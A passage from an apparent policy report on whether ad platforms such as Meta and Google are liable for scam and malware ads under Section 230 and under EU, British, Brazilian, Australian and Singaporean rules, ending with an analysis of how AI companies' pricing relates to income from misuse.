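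The statute makes no exception for material that a service is paid to carry. Since an appeals court ruling of 1997, most courts have also protected services that knew the material was unlawful, which a bookstore could not have expected. (A separate part of Section 230 protects the makers of blocking tools, as in *Zango v. Kaspersky*.)

An early case on ads is *Goddard v. Google*, which a federal court in California dismissed in 2009. Jenna Goddard sued over Google ads that she said had tricked people into paying for ringtones and other mobile subscriptions. She argued that Google had helped to create the ads because its keyword tool suggested "free ringtone" to advertisers who typed "ringtone". The judge considered the tool neutral because advertisers could ignore the suggestion or use it honestly. Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* cites *Goddard* to show that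 courts have applied Section 230 to scam ads for many years.

### Federal crimes and the company's own deception

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law. In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million for letting Canadian online pharmacies advertise prescription drugs to Americans, which led to illegal imports. Google had known about such ads since 2003, and its staff had helped some of the pharmacies improve them. The sum covered the pharmacies' sales to American customers as well as Google's income from the ads, so Google gave up more than it had earned. Google signed an agreement that avoided prosecution, so no court ruled on how much a platform must know before selling an ad becomes a crime. Courts have generally not let private plaintiffs use Section 230's exception for criminal law, even when they sue under a law that also carries criminal penalties.

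A company is also liable for its own deception. LeadClick ran an affiliate network, and some of its affiliates promoted another company's weight-loss products on fake news sites with invented reporters and customer comments. LeadClick did not build the sites, but its staff knew about them, sometimes told affiliates what to change, and bought ad space on real news sites to send visitors to them. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected LeadClick's Section 230 defense and upheld an order to give up $11.9 million.

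Under the court's test, a company that knows about a deception is liable if it takes part in it or has the authority to control the deceptive content. Ad platforms have that authority over every ad they run. But LeadClick's employees knew about particular fake sites and worked with the people behind them, while a platform that sells ad space automatically can usually say that no employee saw the ad.

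### The company's own promises

Christopher Calise bought a car engine kit through a Facebook ad and never received it. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy for her child that looked nothing like the one advertised. They sued Meta, alleging that it sought advertisers in China even though it knew that nearly 30% of their ads broke its rules.

The Ninth Circuit asked where each legal duty came from and what it required Meta to do. Section 230 bars a claim if the duty comes from the company's role as a publisher or would force the company to monitor what others post. The claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition failed because Meta could have avoided liability only by vetting ads. The contract claims survived because a promise creates a duty separate from the company's role as a publisher, even if the promise is to remove other people's content.

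Whether Meta made such a promise is still in dispute. In its terms of service, Meta says it will "take appropriate action" against harmful conduct. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White held that this could bind Meta, and that a clause capping damages was too one-sided to enforce, according to Goldman's *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*. Six months later, in *Bouck v. Meta*, another judge of the same court held that the terms require users not to post scams but state only an aspiration for Meta.

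White allowed Meta to appeal immediately, and the question is now before the Ninth Circuit. Meta told the court in September 2026 that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping every user from seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Meta reads the wording as a warning to users that it may remove what they post. In August 2026, consumer groups argued in NCLC's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026) that the terms show Meta intended to be bound by them.

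Even a win for the users might not protect them for long, because Meta writes the terms and could delete the promise. Deleting it would have some downside for Meta, which uses its promises to reassure users, advertisers and regulators.

### Help in creating the ad

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that someone else provided. In a 2008 case about a roommate-matching site that required users to state their sex and family status, the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses this protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In *Calise*, the users argued that Meta had contributed in this way by soliciting and assisting advertisers. The court disagreed because Meta gave honest advertisers the same help.

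Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, got further by challenging the ad tools themselves. From 2019 he found Facebook ads that used his name and likeness to promote fraudulent investments. He complained repeatedly and sued in 2021, according to Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case because it was a disputed question of fact whether Meta's tools were neutral or had contributed to the ads' content.

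On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg decided two cases about similar stock frauds in opposite ways. In one of them, *Bouck*, the plaintiffs were investors who had followed ads showing financiers such as Savita Subramanian of Bank of America, who had no connection to the ads. Tushnet's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* describes the three Meta tools at issue. Flexible Format chooses among the advertiser's images and layouts. Dynamic Creative recombines the advertiser's pictures, video and text for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses AI to produce new text and images.

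Seeborg held that Section 230 allows a service to arrange what users provide but not to create the information itself. He relied partly on the test in which a Reuters reporter asked for ads offering 10% a week. Advantage+ Creative repeated the offer and added lines of its own, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The investors could therefore argue that Meta had written some of the false statements. (A later section considers whether AI output as such is immune.)

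The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial advisers whose likenesses fraudsters had stolen for ads. They argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads by finding the people most likely to respond. Judge Seeborg dismissed their complaint, reasoning that the fraudsters had chosen the content and that the tools for spreading it were neutral.

The two rulings distinguish between writing an ad and choosing who sees it. This distinction is legally workable, but it does not reflect how much each kind of assistance helps a criminal. A fraudster can write "guaranteed returns" alone but needs help to find the thousand people most likely to believe it. Both rulings also concern the plaintiffs' allegations, and no court has yet found as a fact that Meta's tools wrote part of a fraudulent ad.

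### The securities law that ended *Bouck*

The ads in *Bouck* led to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers recommended a Chinese penny stock called China Liberal Education Holdings. Its price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days, while the organizers sold shares from a secret stake of 240 million. On January 30, 2025, the price fell to 15 cents. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

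Seeborg dismissed their suit on June 11, 2026, in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). The dismissal was based on the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). In 1995 Congress had made it harder to bring class actions for securities fraud under federal law, and lawyers responded by suing under state law. SLUSA bars large class actions under state law that allege a misrepresentation in connection with buying or selling a nationally traded security.

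The investors had earlier overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped write the ads. Meta then argued that, if it had, the case was about its own false statements, which had led the investors to buy shares. The investors answered that the ads mentioned only trading groups, not the stock. Seeborg held that this made no difference, because without the fake endorsements they would not have joined the groups or bought the shares. If the ads had not influenced the purchases, the claims would have failed anyway, since Meta would not have caused the losses.

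The investors may sue again under federal securities law, but the Supreme Court has ruled that private plaintiffs cannot sue someone for aiding a securities fraud. They would have to show that Meta itself made the false statement, which under a 2011 decision means that Meta had ultimate authority over it. In Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026), the law professor Seth Oranburg argues that a platform whose AI controls the finished ad might qualify. No court has decided this, and an advertiser who approves the final text would seem to keep ultimate authority over it. Investors can still sue individually under state law, but few have lost enough to make that worthwhile.

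On July 17 Judge William Orrick dismissed two related suits over other Chinese penny stocks, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for the same reason. The investors appealed in August, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

The advisers suing Meta in *Suddeth* have fared no better. *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense* (Smith, Mottahed and Fisher, 2026) suggested that they could use *Bouck* as a guide in rewriting their complaint. Instead, they dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp chats, according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026). At a hearing in August, Seeborg called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

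### Why getting past immunity is not winning

SLUSA matters only when victims bought securities. In other cases, a plaintiff who overcomes a Section 230 defense must still prove the underlying claim, which for fraud usually means proving that the platform aided and abetted it. In California, the plaintiff must show that the platform knew about the particular wrong and gave the wrongdoer substantial assistance.

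In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court set a demanding standard for aiding and abetting under a federal antiterrorism law. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for hosting the group's recruiting material. The justices unanimously held that the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. The companies had known in general that the group used their services, but their algorithms treated its material like any other content. The Court also reasoned that the more remote the help, the more the plaintiff must show about what the defendant knew and intended.

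The family also alleged that Google had approved Islamic State videos to receive a share of advertising revenue. The Court found this too vague because the complaint did not rule out that Google had approved only one video and paid only $50. Plaintiffs in ad cases may do better with evidence of larger sums. An ad platform also reviews each ad and takes the advertiser's money, which is a closer relationship than the one in *Taamneh*.

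In the second Supreme Court case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court ruled unanimously on March 25, 2026, for an internet provider that had kept serving customers accused of pirating music. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is liable for users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that liability "merely for failing to terminate" infringing accounts would go beyond the Court's precedents, as quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026).

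If courts applied the *Cox* rule to fraud, a platform that kept an advertiser it strongly suspected of fraud would not be liable, because it sells the same service to everyone. But *Cox* is a copyright decision and does not replace the states' rules on aiding fraud, which require knowledge rather than intent. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but argued for keeping other forms of secondary liability.

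In *Bouck*, Seeborg made it unusually easy to allege that a platform knew about a scam. He agreed that knowing about fraud in general is not enough, and that the approval of a scam ad in a routine review would often prove little. But these ads promised returns of 30% to 40% a day, which he thought so absurd that a jury could infer actual knowledge from the review alone. Meta objected that software had reviewed the ads. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance on that basis.

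Tushnet notes a difficulty with this reasoning. Fraud victims normally have to show that they reasonably relied on the false statement. A more ridiculous ad makes it easier to argue that Meta must have known, but harder to argue that the victim was reasonable to believe it.

Meta's penalty bids might be better evidence of knowledge. Charging an advertiser more because software rates it 90% likely to be a fraud shows suspicion of that particular advertiser. No court has decided whether such a score amounts to knowledge, and Meta could argue that it acted on its suspicion by making the ads harder to place.

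A plaintiff can prove negligence without showing that the defendant knew of the wrongdoing, but must show that the defendant owed a duty of care. American law rarely requires businesses to protect people from strangers' crimes. The *Bouck* investors overcame this obstacle because they alleged that Meta had helped the fraudsters, not just failed to stop them.

Finally, the plaintiff must prove that the ad caused the loss. This can be difficult when a fake adviser persuades the victim after the ad, often over weeks of private messages. It can also be difficult with harmful software, because an infostealer may take a password months before a different criminal uses it, and the victim may have no way to show which infection was responsible.

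### The case for Section 230

Any company that lets the public buy ads without a salesperson will sometimes sell one to a criminal. Goldman argues that if users can hold platforms liable for breaking a general promise to act "appropriately," platforms could become responsible for every sale that goes wrong. One plaintiff in *Calise* arranged through Facebook Marketplace to swap cars with a man, who stole the plaintiff's car when they met. Facebook could not have supervised that meeting. A court that decides which responses to fraud are appropriate also takes over the editorial judgments that Section 230 leaves to the platform.

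*Bouck* illustrates the danger that led Congress to act in 1996. If approving an ad gives a platform knowledge of the ad's content, a platform that screens every ad takes on more legal risk than one that screens none. Tushnet makes this objection to Seeborg's ruling and adds that human review is unrealistic for a company of Meta's size. Automated screening catches billions of bad ads a year, and a rule that discourages it could leave users worse off even if some victims won compensation.

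Defenders also argue that a baker who asks Advantage+ Creative for a livelier ad uses the same software as a fraudster promoting a fake investment, and that only the fraudster knows the investment is fake. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who criticized *Bouck*, accept that the judge could have denied immunity because Meta had materially contributed to the ads. They object that he went further and treated AI-generated text as Meta's own creation, which no court in the Ninth Circuit had done before. Platforms might respond to such rulings by withdrawing tools that mostly help small businesses without an advertising agency.

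The cost of litigation matters as much as its outcome. If a trial would cost a small ad network $2 million, the network would do better to settle for $1 million even if it were certain to win, and better still to refuse any advertiser who might provoke a suit. Section 230 lets the network get the suit dismissed early.

On August 10, 2026, in a case about social media's effects on young people, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. Companies that lose a Section 230 argument must therefore usually wait until the case ends to appeal, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). Meta's appeal in *Calise* can go ahead because the trial judge gave special permission. The digital rights group EFF (2026) criticized the decision for exposing sites that host users' speech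 to long litigation.

Section 230 does not protect the fraudsters either. Federal prosecutors charged seven people over the China Liberal scheme and won more than $200 million in forfeiture, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. That is up to two thirds of what the investors say they lost, though forfeited money does not automatically reach victims.

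These arguments are stronger for free posts and small companies than for ads on the largest platforms. Meta can afford to litigate, and it already reviews ads before it takes money for them. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the court's main opinion in *Calise*, argued in a separate opinion that immunity encourages "willful blindness" when a company profits from unlawful content. He wanted the court to return in a suitable case to the old rule for distributors, which would make a platform liable for ads it knew, or should have known, were fraudulent.

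### Government suits and pending bills

Public authorities have begun suing Meta over scam ads, relying largely on documents that Reuters published. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, in a case that also concerns children's safety, and Santa Clara County, California, sued in May 2026. The Consumer Federation of America, a private group, sued in Washington, DC, in April 2026. Meta moved to dismiss that case in June, citing *Goddard* and other decisions, and the federation responded in July that Section 230 does not give Meta the "sweeping immunity" it wants, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

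On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scams. Its attorney general, Peter Neronha, announced Google's pharmacy forfeiture in 2011 as a federal prosecutor. Stanciuc reports that one ad in the complaint, which promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days, ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state alleges that Meta told users it was keeping them safe while exposing them to fraud, and that its AI tools sometimes helped the scammers. Both allegations concern Meta's own conduct, like the claims that succeeded in *LeadClick* and survived in *Bouck*.

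Rhode Island also wants the court to order Meta to deal with scam ads and to appoint a monitor. This request is more vulnerable to a Section 230 defense, because a duty to find and remove advertisers' ads closely resembles the vetting that the Ninth Circuit refused to require in *Calise*. A Rhode Island court does not have to follow that decision. Penalties for false statements about safety are easier to defend, but Meta could limit future penalties by changing what it says instead of which ads it runs.

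Private suits also continue to fail. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a case over scam real estate ads on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

A bill that Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced in December 2025 would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Courts would then have to decide again whether a platform that reviews ads is a publisher or a distributor, the question on which Prodigy lost. The Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act, from Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno, would instead require platforms to verify advertisers and take reasonable steps against scam ads, which is closer to the negligence rule in the previous section. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

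### Harmful software

No US court appears to have decided whether an ad platform is liable for an ad that led to harmful software. The adware cases of 2005 to 2007 were against the software's makers and the companies that advertised through it. Platforms have sued advertisers over malware. In 2019 Facebook sued ILikeAd, a Hong Kong company that it accused of tricking people into installing malware and then running ads from their accounts. In 2023 Google sued people who had promoted a malicious fake version of its Bard chatbot.

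The nearest precedent is a suit against Apple by Hadona Diep, who downloaded what she thought was a cryptocurrency wallet from the App Store and had her coins stolen by it. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims that Apple should have kept the app out of the store. Section 230 would probably also bar a claim that Google should have rejected an ad for an infected PDF reader.

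The newer rulings would only partly help victims of harmful software. SLUSA would not bar their claims, because they bought no shares. If a platform's AI had written a false claim that an installer was the official one, they could cite *Bouck* against a Section 230 defense. But the judge in *Bouck* inferred knowledge from the absurdity of the ads, and an ad for a free PDF editor is not absurd. Google would have had little reason to suspect TamperedChef before the program began stealing passwords.

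In *Calise*, the Ninth Circuit suggested that the users might have fared better if they had accused Meta of failing to warn them, because a duty to warn does not require a company to vet or remove anything. A platform that discovers malware in an ad often knows which signed-in users clicked it, and a prompt warning could let them change their passwords before a thief uses them. California law imposes a duty to warn only where the company has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, and no court has decided whether selling the ad creates one.

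## Liability and duties outside the United States

Other governments have been more willing than the United States to make ad platforms pay for harmful ads. Some give platforms immunity only if they meet certain conditions, some shift victims' losses to banks and then partly to platforms, and some impose duties backed by fines. Several of the strongest rules were still unfinished in December 2026. Nearly all of these rules target scams, and they only partly cover harmful software.

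### Immunity with conditions

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, protects a company from liability for material it stores for others, including advertisers, if it does not know the material is illegal or removes it promptly after finding out. For protection against damages claims, the company also must not have been aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A user's report counts as knowledge if a careful company could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the ad was illegal. In most American courts, the same report would not weaken a Section 230 defense.

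If a platform loses this protection, the victim must still have a claim, such as negligence, under the law of a member state and prove that the ad caused the loss.

Under the DSA, authorities cannot require platforms to monitor everything they carry, and platforms do not lose their protection merely because they search voluntarily for illegal material. This solves only part of the problem Prodigy faced, because a platform that finds a scam ad then knows about it and has to act.

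The protection covers only neutral hosts. In 2010, in cases brought by Louis Vuitton and others over Google's search ads, the EU Court of Justice held that a company does not lose the protection just by charging for an ad, but that helping to write the ad's text can count against it. A European court hearing a case like *Bouck* would therefore have to decide, much as Judge Seeborg did, whether Meta's AI tools wrote part of the ad.

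Data protection law can make a platform liable despite the hosting exemption. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the same court considered an anonymous ad on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and gave her photos and phone number. The site removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the site shared responsibility for the personal data in its ads. It should have identified ads containing sensitive data before publishing them, and refused them unless the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. The hosting exemption did not excuse its failure to do so.

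The duty to check ads in advance concerns sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life. An investment ad with a stolen photo of a banker usually contains no sensitive data, although the banker could cite *Russmedia* to argue that the exemption is no defense to other data protection claims. An ad for a fake PDF reader usually contains no personal data.

Under a 2014 Brazilian law, platforms were generally liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court held that this protection was partly unconstitutional. The court now presumes that platforms are liable for unlawful material in ads and paid boosts, even if nobody has reported it. A platform can avoid liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to take the material down. The court ruled out strict liability, and its decision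 applies only to later events.

The presumption weakens platforms' incentive to stay ignorant of fraud, because a Brazilian victim does not have to prove what the platform knew. It also makes the platform produce the evidence, so Meta might have to explain its 95% ban threshold in a Brazilian court.

### Risk duties and the Commission's inquiries

The DSA places further duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of a new law on payments, includes "malicious or fraudulent online content" among these risks.

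These duties cover a platform's whole system rather than individual ads, so the European Commission can act without proving that the platform knew about a particular fraud. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue. Because the fine does not depend on the number of victims, one more scam ad adds little to a platform's expected cost unless it helps show that the system is failing.

Enforcement has been slow. The duties have applied to Facebook and Instagram since August 2023, but the Commission did not issue its preliminary finding against Meta until December 3, 2026. In September 2025 it asked Apple, Google, Microsoft and Booking.com how they dealt with financial scams, including fake banking apps. By the end of that year it had sent Meta a formal request about scam ads, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Reuters, in the series republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, that there were "doubts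 about compliance". Meta's estimate of 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day dates from December 2024, more than a year after the duties took effect, so they had evidently not solved the problem by then.

The largest platforms must also keep a public *ad repository*, a searchable record of each ad, who paid for it, when it ran and how many people it reached. They must keep each entry until a year after the ad last appeared. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its repository lacked basic information such as an ad's content and who had paid for it.

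The repository is least useful for studying scams. When a platform removes an ad as illegal or against its rules, it must also remove the ad's content and the advertiser's name from the repository, leaving mainly the reasons for the removal. Outsiders can see the scam ads a platform missed but learn little about those it caught. Even the missed ads are a poor sample in Meta's case, because the company searched its own library, also in Europe, for the ads regulators were likely to find.

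### Who repays the victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a fraudster money by bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per case. This gives banks a strong reason to stop suspicious payments and close fraudsters' accounts, but a platform that carried the fraudster's ad pays nothing.

A bank may have to repay scam victims far more than the platform earned from the ads. Cavaglieri, in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*, cites the research firm Fenimore Harper, which found that advertisers had spent more than £21,000 in one month on over 250 Meta ads for an investment scam featuring deepfakes of Prime Minister Keir Starmer. Reimbursing a single victim at the limit would cost banks about four times that amount. Banks therefore want platforms to contribute.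 The payments company Revolut has estimated that about 75% of this kind of fraud starts on social platforms, according to the vendor Binar, though Revolut would save money if platforms had to pay.

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would make platforms pay in some cases. It works in steps:

1. A bank refunds a customer, either because a thief made a payment without permission or because a fraudster posed as the customer's own bank.
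2. If the fraud began with something published online, the bank must report it to the company hosting it without undue delay.
3. If the host knew about the illegal material, or was aware of facts that made its illegality apparent, and did not remove it promptly, it must compensate the bank.

Suppose a search ad leads to a copy of a bank's website. One customer loses €4,000, and the bank refunds the money and reports the ad. If the search company leaves the ad up and other customers lose €20,000, the bank can recover the €20,000 from the company, but not the first €4,000 unless the company already had reason to know about the ad. The company might have earned a few hundred euros from the ad, so removing it as soon as the report arrives is cheaper than leaving it up. But the company saves nothing under this rule by finding the ad before the report, so banks, which see the losses, would do much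 of the detection.

The most profitable scam ads fall outside the rule. A bank owes no refund under the rule on impersonation when a customer sends money to a fake investment adviser, because the customer authorized the payment and the adviser did not pose as the bank (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The bank then has nothing to recover from the platform. Lawmakers thought a general right to fraud refunds would be disproportionate and feared that it would make customers less careful. According to the law firm Freshfields, the negotiators also discussed broader liability rules for large technology companies but kept only the banks' right to recover money from hosts.

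A bank that does not check a payment for signs of fraud would have to refund a customer who suffers a loss, and the clause on hosts would not let it recover the money from a platform, even when the platform was at fault.

To prevent investment scams, the regulation relies on checks before an ad runs. The largest platforms and search engines would have to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorization, such as a registration number, and refuse those who provide none. They would have to make their best efforts to check the number, for example against public registers, but only through proportionate automated checks. The advertiser remains responsible for the number's accuracy. A fraudster could copy a real firm's number and claim to act for that firm. The ads in *Bouck* promoted trading groups rather than a particular investment, so their sponsors might also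 have denied advertising a financial service.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the text 27 to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on December 1, and the final vote was due on December 14. The rules on refunds and recovery apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so they cannot affect platforms before late 2028. The Commission's review of how they work for platforms is due five years after entry into force, around 2032.

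Meta had prepared for much broader liability, covering its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain, at a cost of up to $9.3 billion. Reuters did not report whether this was a yearly figure or how Meta's staff had calculated it. If it was yearly, it exceeds the $7 billion a year that Meta earned worldwide from ads with clear signs of fraud, so selling such ads to Europeans would have lost money. In 2025 Meta internally gave its handling of scams the highest possible score for regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risk.

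The rules that governments have adopted or agreed would cost Meta far less than $9.3 billion. If a person in London or Paris lost €50,000 to a fake adviser they found through a Facebook ad, neither the British rule nor the planned EU one would make Meta repay any of it. The $9.3 billion figure estimates what full liability might cost, not what Meta would owe under existing law.

### Duties with penalties

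Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the largest social networks and search services to use proportionate systems to keep people from seeing fraudulent ads and to remove such ads quickly once aware of them. These duties were not yet in force in early December 2026. In July, the regulator Ofcom published a draft code with nearly 40 measures and took comments on it until October 2. The measures include banning people who post scam ads and stopping them from opening new accounts, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026). On December 1 the Home Office and the Treasury backed the proposals, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026).

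A platform that follows the code will count as having met its duty. Its main cost is therefore adopting the measures, not covering its users' losses, and it can plan for that cost. But a company can follow every measure while fraudsters find methods the code does not cover.

Ofcom will be able to fine a company that ignores the duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom publishes proposals to tackle scam adverts and improve user-to-user platform safety*. For Meta, 10% of 2025 revenue is more than even the disputed estimate of its yearly income from scams and banned goods. The threat of fines will have little effect until the duties apply, and the consumer group Which? had urged the government to prevent further delays, by legislation if necessary. Meta's policy staff boasted internally that they had stalled regulation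 in Britain and elsewhere, but Reuters did not report how much of the delay they caused.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, enacted in February 2025, requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The maximum penalty is the largest of about A$50 million, three times the benefit from the breach, and 30% of the company's turnover while the breach lasted. Unlike a flat fine, the benefit-based amount grows with the platform's income from scams. Victims can also seek compensation, and their losses can be divided between a bank, a telecoms company and a platform if each failed in its duties.

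Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act binds a company only after the government has designated its industry, and industry codes then set the detailed requirements. The government chose to start with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, including search advertising. There is little evidence yet of the act's effects. Australians' reported scam losses fell by about a quarter in 2024, to roughly A$2 billion, but that was before Parliament passed the act.

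Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, in force since February 2024, lets the authorities order a service to remove material or block an account. For scams and malicious cyber activity, they need only suspect that someone is preparing an offense. They can also require designated services, including Facebook, to adopt preventive systems. The police first used this power in September 2025, when they ordered Meta to act against scammers on Facebook who impersonated government officials.

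A company that disobeys such an order faces a fine of up to S$1 million (about US$780,000), plus more for each day it continues. Meta earned roughly S$1 million worldwide in an hour from ads with clear signs of fraud, so the fine alone could hardly explain why it complies. The authorities can also have access to a service blocked if it does not comply, which would cost Meta its advertising income in the country.

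Singapore police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had met the scammers through Facebook or Instagram. In Meta's tests, compulsory verification reduced scam ads in Singapore, as it did in Taiwan. After Reuters asked about Meta's conduct in late 2025, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs demanded a formal explanation from the company and said the ministry would extend its verification rules.

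The Reuters reporter's test ads allow a rough comparison of these approaches. Meta's system blocked the ads in Taiwan and Singapore but let him target the EU, Britain and Brazil, and they began to go live within 20 minutes, although the DSA and the Brazilian ruling already applied. The test was small, with one reporter spending a few hundred dollars, and a court might not have found the ads illegal because they only asked about high returns. It shows that the European and Brazilian rules did not make Meta check who was buying an ad, but it shows little about how well those rules work after someone reports one.

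### How far the rules reach harmful software

Whether an ad for harmful software comes under these rules depends mostly on how each law defines the harm:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Ads for harmful software |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Covered as illegal content |
| *Russmedia* | In force | Covered only if the ad contains personal data |
| Brazilian Supreme Court ruling | In force | Covered if the ad is unlawful |
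| British bank reimbursement | In force | Covered only if the victim is tricked into making a transfer |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Awaiting Parliament's final vote | Covered if the software leads to a payment the bank must refund |
| British fraudulent advertising duties | Awaiting Ofcom's final code | Covered if the ad amounts to a listed fraud offense |
| Australian framework | Enacted, but binding only on designated industries | Probably covered if the ad deceives someone into installing it |
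| Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act | In force | Covered by name, as malicious cyber activity |

The EU's payment rules, written for fraud, fit an infostealer better than they fit a fake investment. If a thief uses a banking password stolen by an infostealer to move money, the customer never authorized the payment, so the bank must normally refund it. The bank could then claim the money from a platform that kept running the ad after learning what it led to. The British rule would not cover the same victim, because no one tricked them into sending the money, so they would have to rely on the separate law on unauthorized payments.

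Britain's advertising duties apply to a list of fraud and financial offenses that does not include computer misuse. An ad for a fake copy of a well-known program could still be covered, because it makes a false statement for gain. An ad for adware that does roughly what the ad promises, but hides its other functions in a consent screen, would be harder to cover.

Most of these rules would have done little against TamperedChef, because its victims had nothing to report for eight weeks. In Brazil, Google could also have argued that a diligent check would have found nothing. The rules are more useful against the hijacked accounts that advertised fake versions of 7-Zip and LibreOffice, because the makers of those programs could recognize and report them.

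The direct duties largely do not cover ads resold through exchanges. The DSA's rules on risk and repositories apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and the British duties apply only to the biggest social networks and search services. A malicious ad that reached a news site through four resellers would come under neither. The EU's hosting rules might apply to a company that stored the ad, but the well-known exchange may never have held a copy, as in the 2011 campaign. The enforcement actions against Meta and X described here concern scams, impersonation or transparency, not ads that delivered harmful software.

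## How AI companies earn from misuse and how they police it

An *AI deployer* is a company that offers an AI model to users or customers, whether or not it trained the model. Examples are OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude. *Misuse* is a third party's use of a product to harm someone else, against the provider's rules. A scammer who uses a chatbot to write to victims is misusing it, and a seller of fake investments who advertises on Facebook is misusing its ad system. Both are customers, but the companies calculate their charges differently.

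### How income follows harm

Advertisers bid according to what a click is worth to them, so a fraudster's bid reflects the expected takings. Suppose two fraudsters compete for a click, one expecting to steal an average of $4 from each person who clicks and the other $3. Under the second-price rule, the platform receives $3. If a more convincing story doubles what both can steal, the platform receives $6. If the nearest rival is instead an honest company bidding $2, the platform receives $2 with either story, but the more convincing one lets the fraudster outbid honest companies in more auctions.

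Many AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose a fraudster uses two million tokens, at $10 per million, to write to 1,000 people. The bill is $20, even if a better story doubles the amount stolen. Writing to 10,000 people raises the bill to $200, so the company earns more from a larger fraud. But a business translating its product manuals pays the same price per token, and the fraudster cannot displace it by offering more.

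| Source of income | If each victim loses twice as much | If the fraud reaches twice as many people |
|---|---|---|
| Ad auction | Up to twice as much, depending on rival bids | About twice as much |
| Price per token | No change | Up to twice as much, depending on how much new text it needs |
| Subscription | No change | No change, unless the fraudster needs a second account |
| Commission on purchases | Twice as much | Twice as much |

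Some of the worst misuse earns AI companies very little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a single subscriber who used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. An Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages used free accounts, so Anthropic earned nothing and paid for the computing.

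A company that earns $20 a month from a fraudster has little reason to tolerate the fraud, but it also has little reason to spend $1,000 investigating. It still does not bear the victims' losses. Its cheapest response is to ban suspects quickly. If a wrongful ban costs the company a year of subscription fees, $240, and a missed fraudster costs it $500, the formula for the ban threshold tells it to ban any account with more than a 32% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 75% in the earlier advertising example. The company would therefore ban many honest users too, because its calculation leaves out their inconvenience.

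### Where AI income depends on the harm

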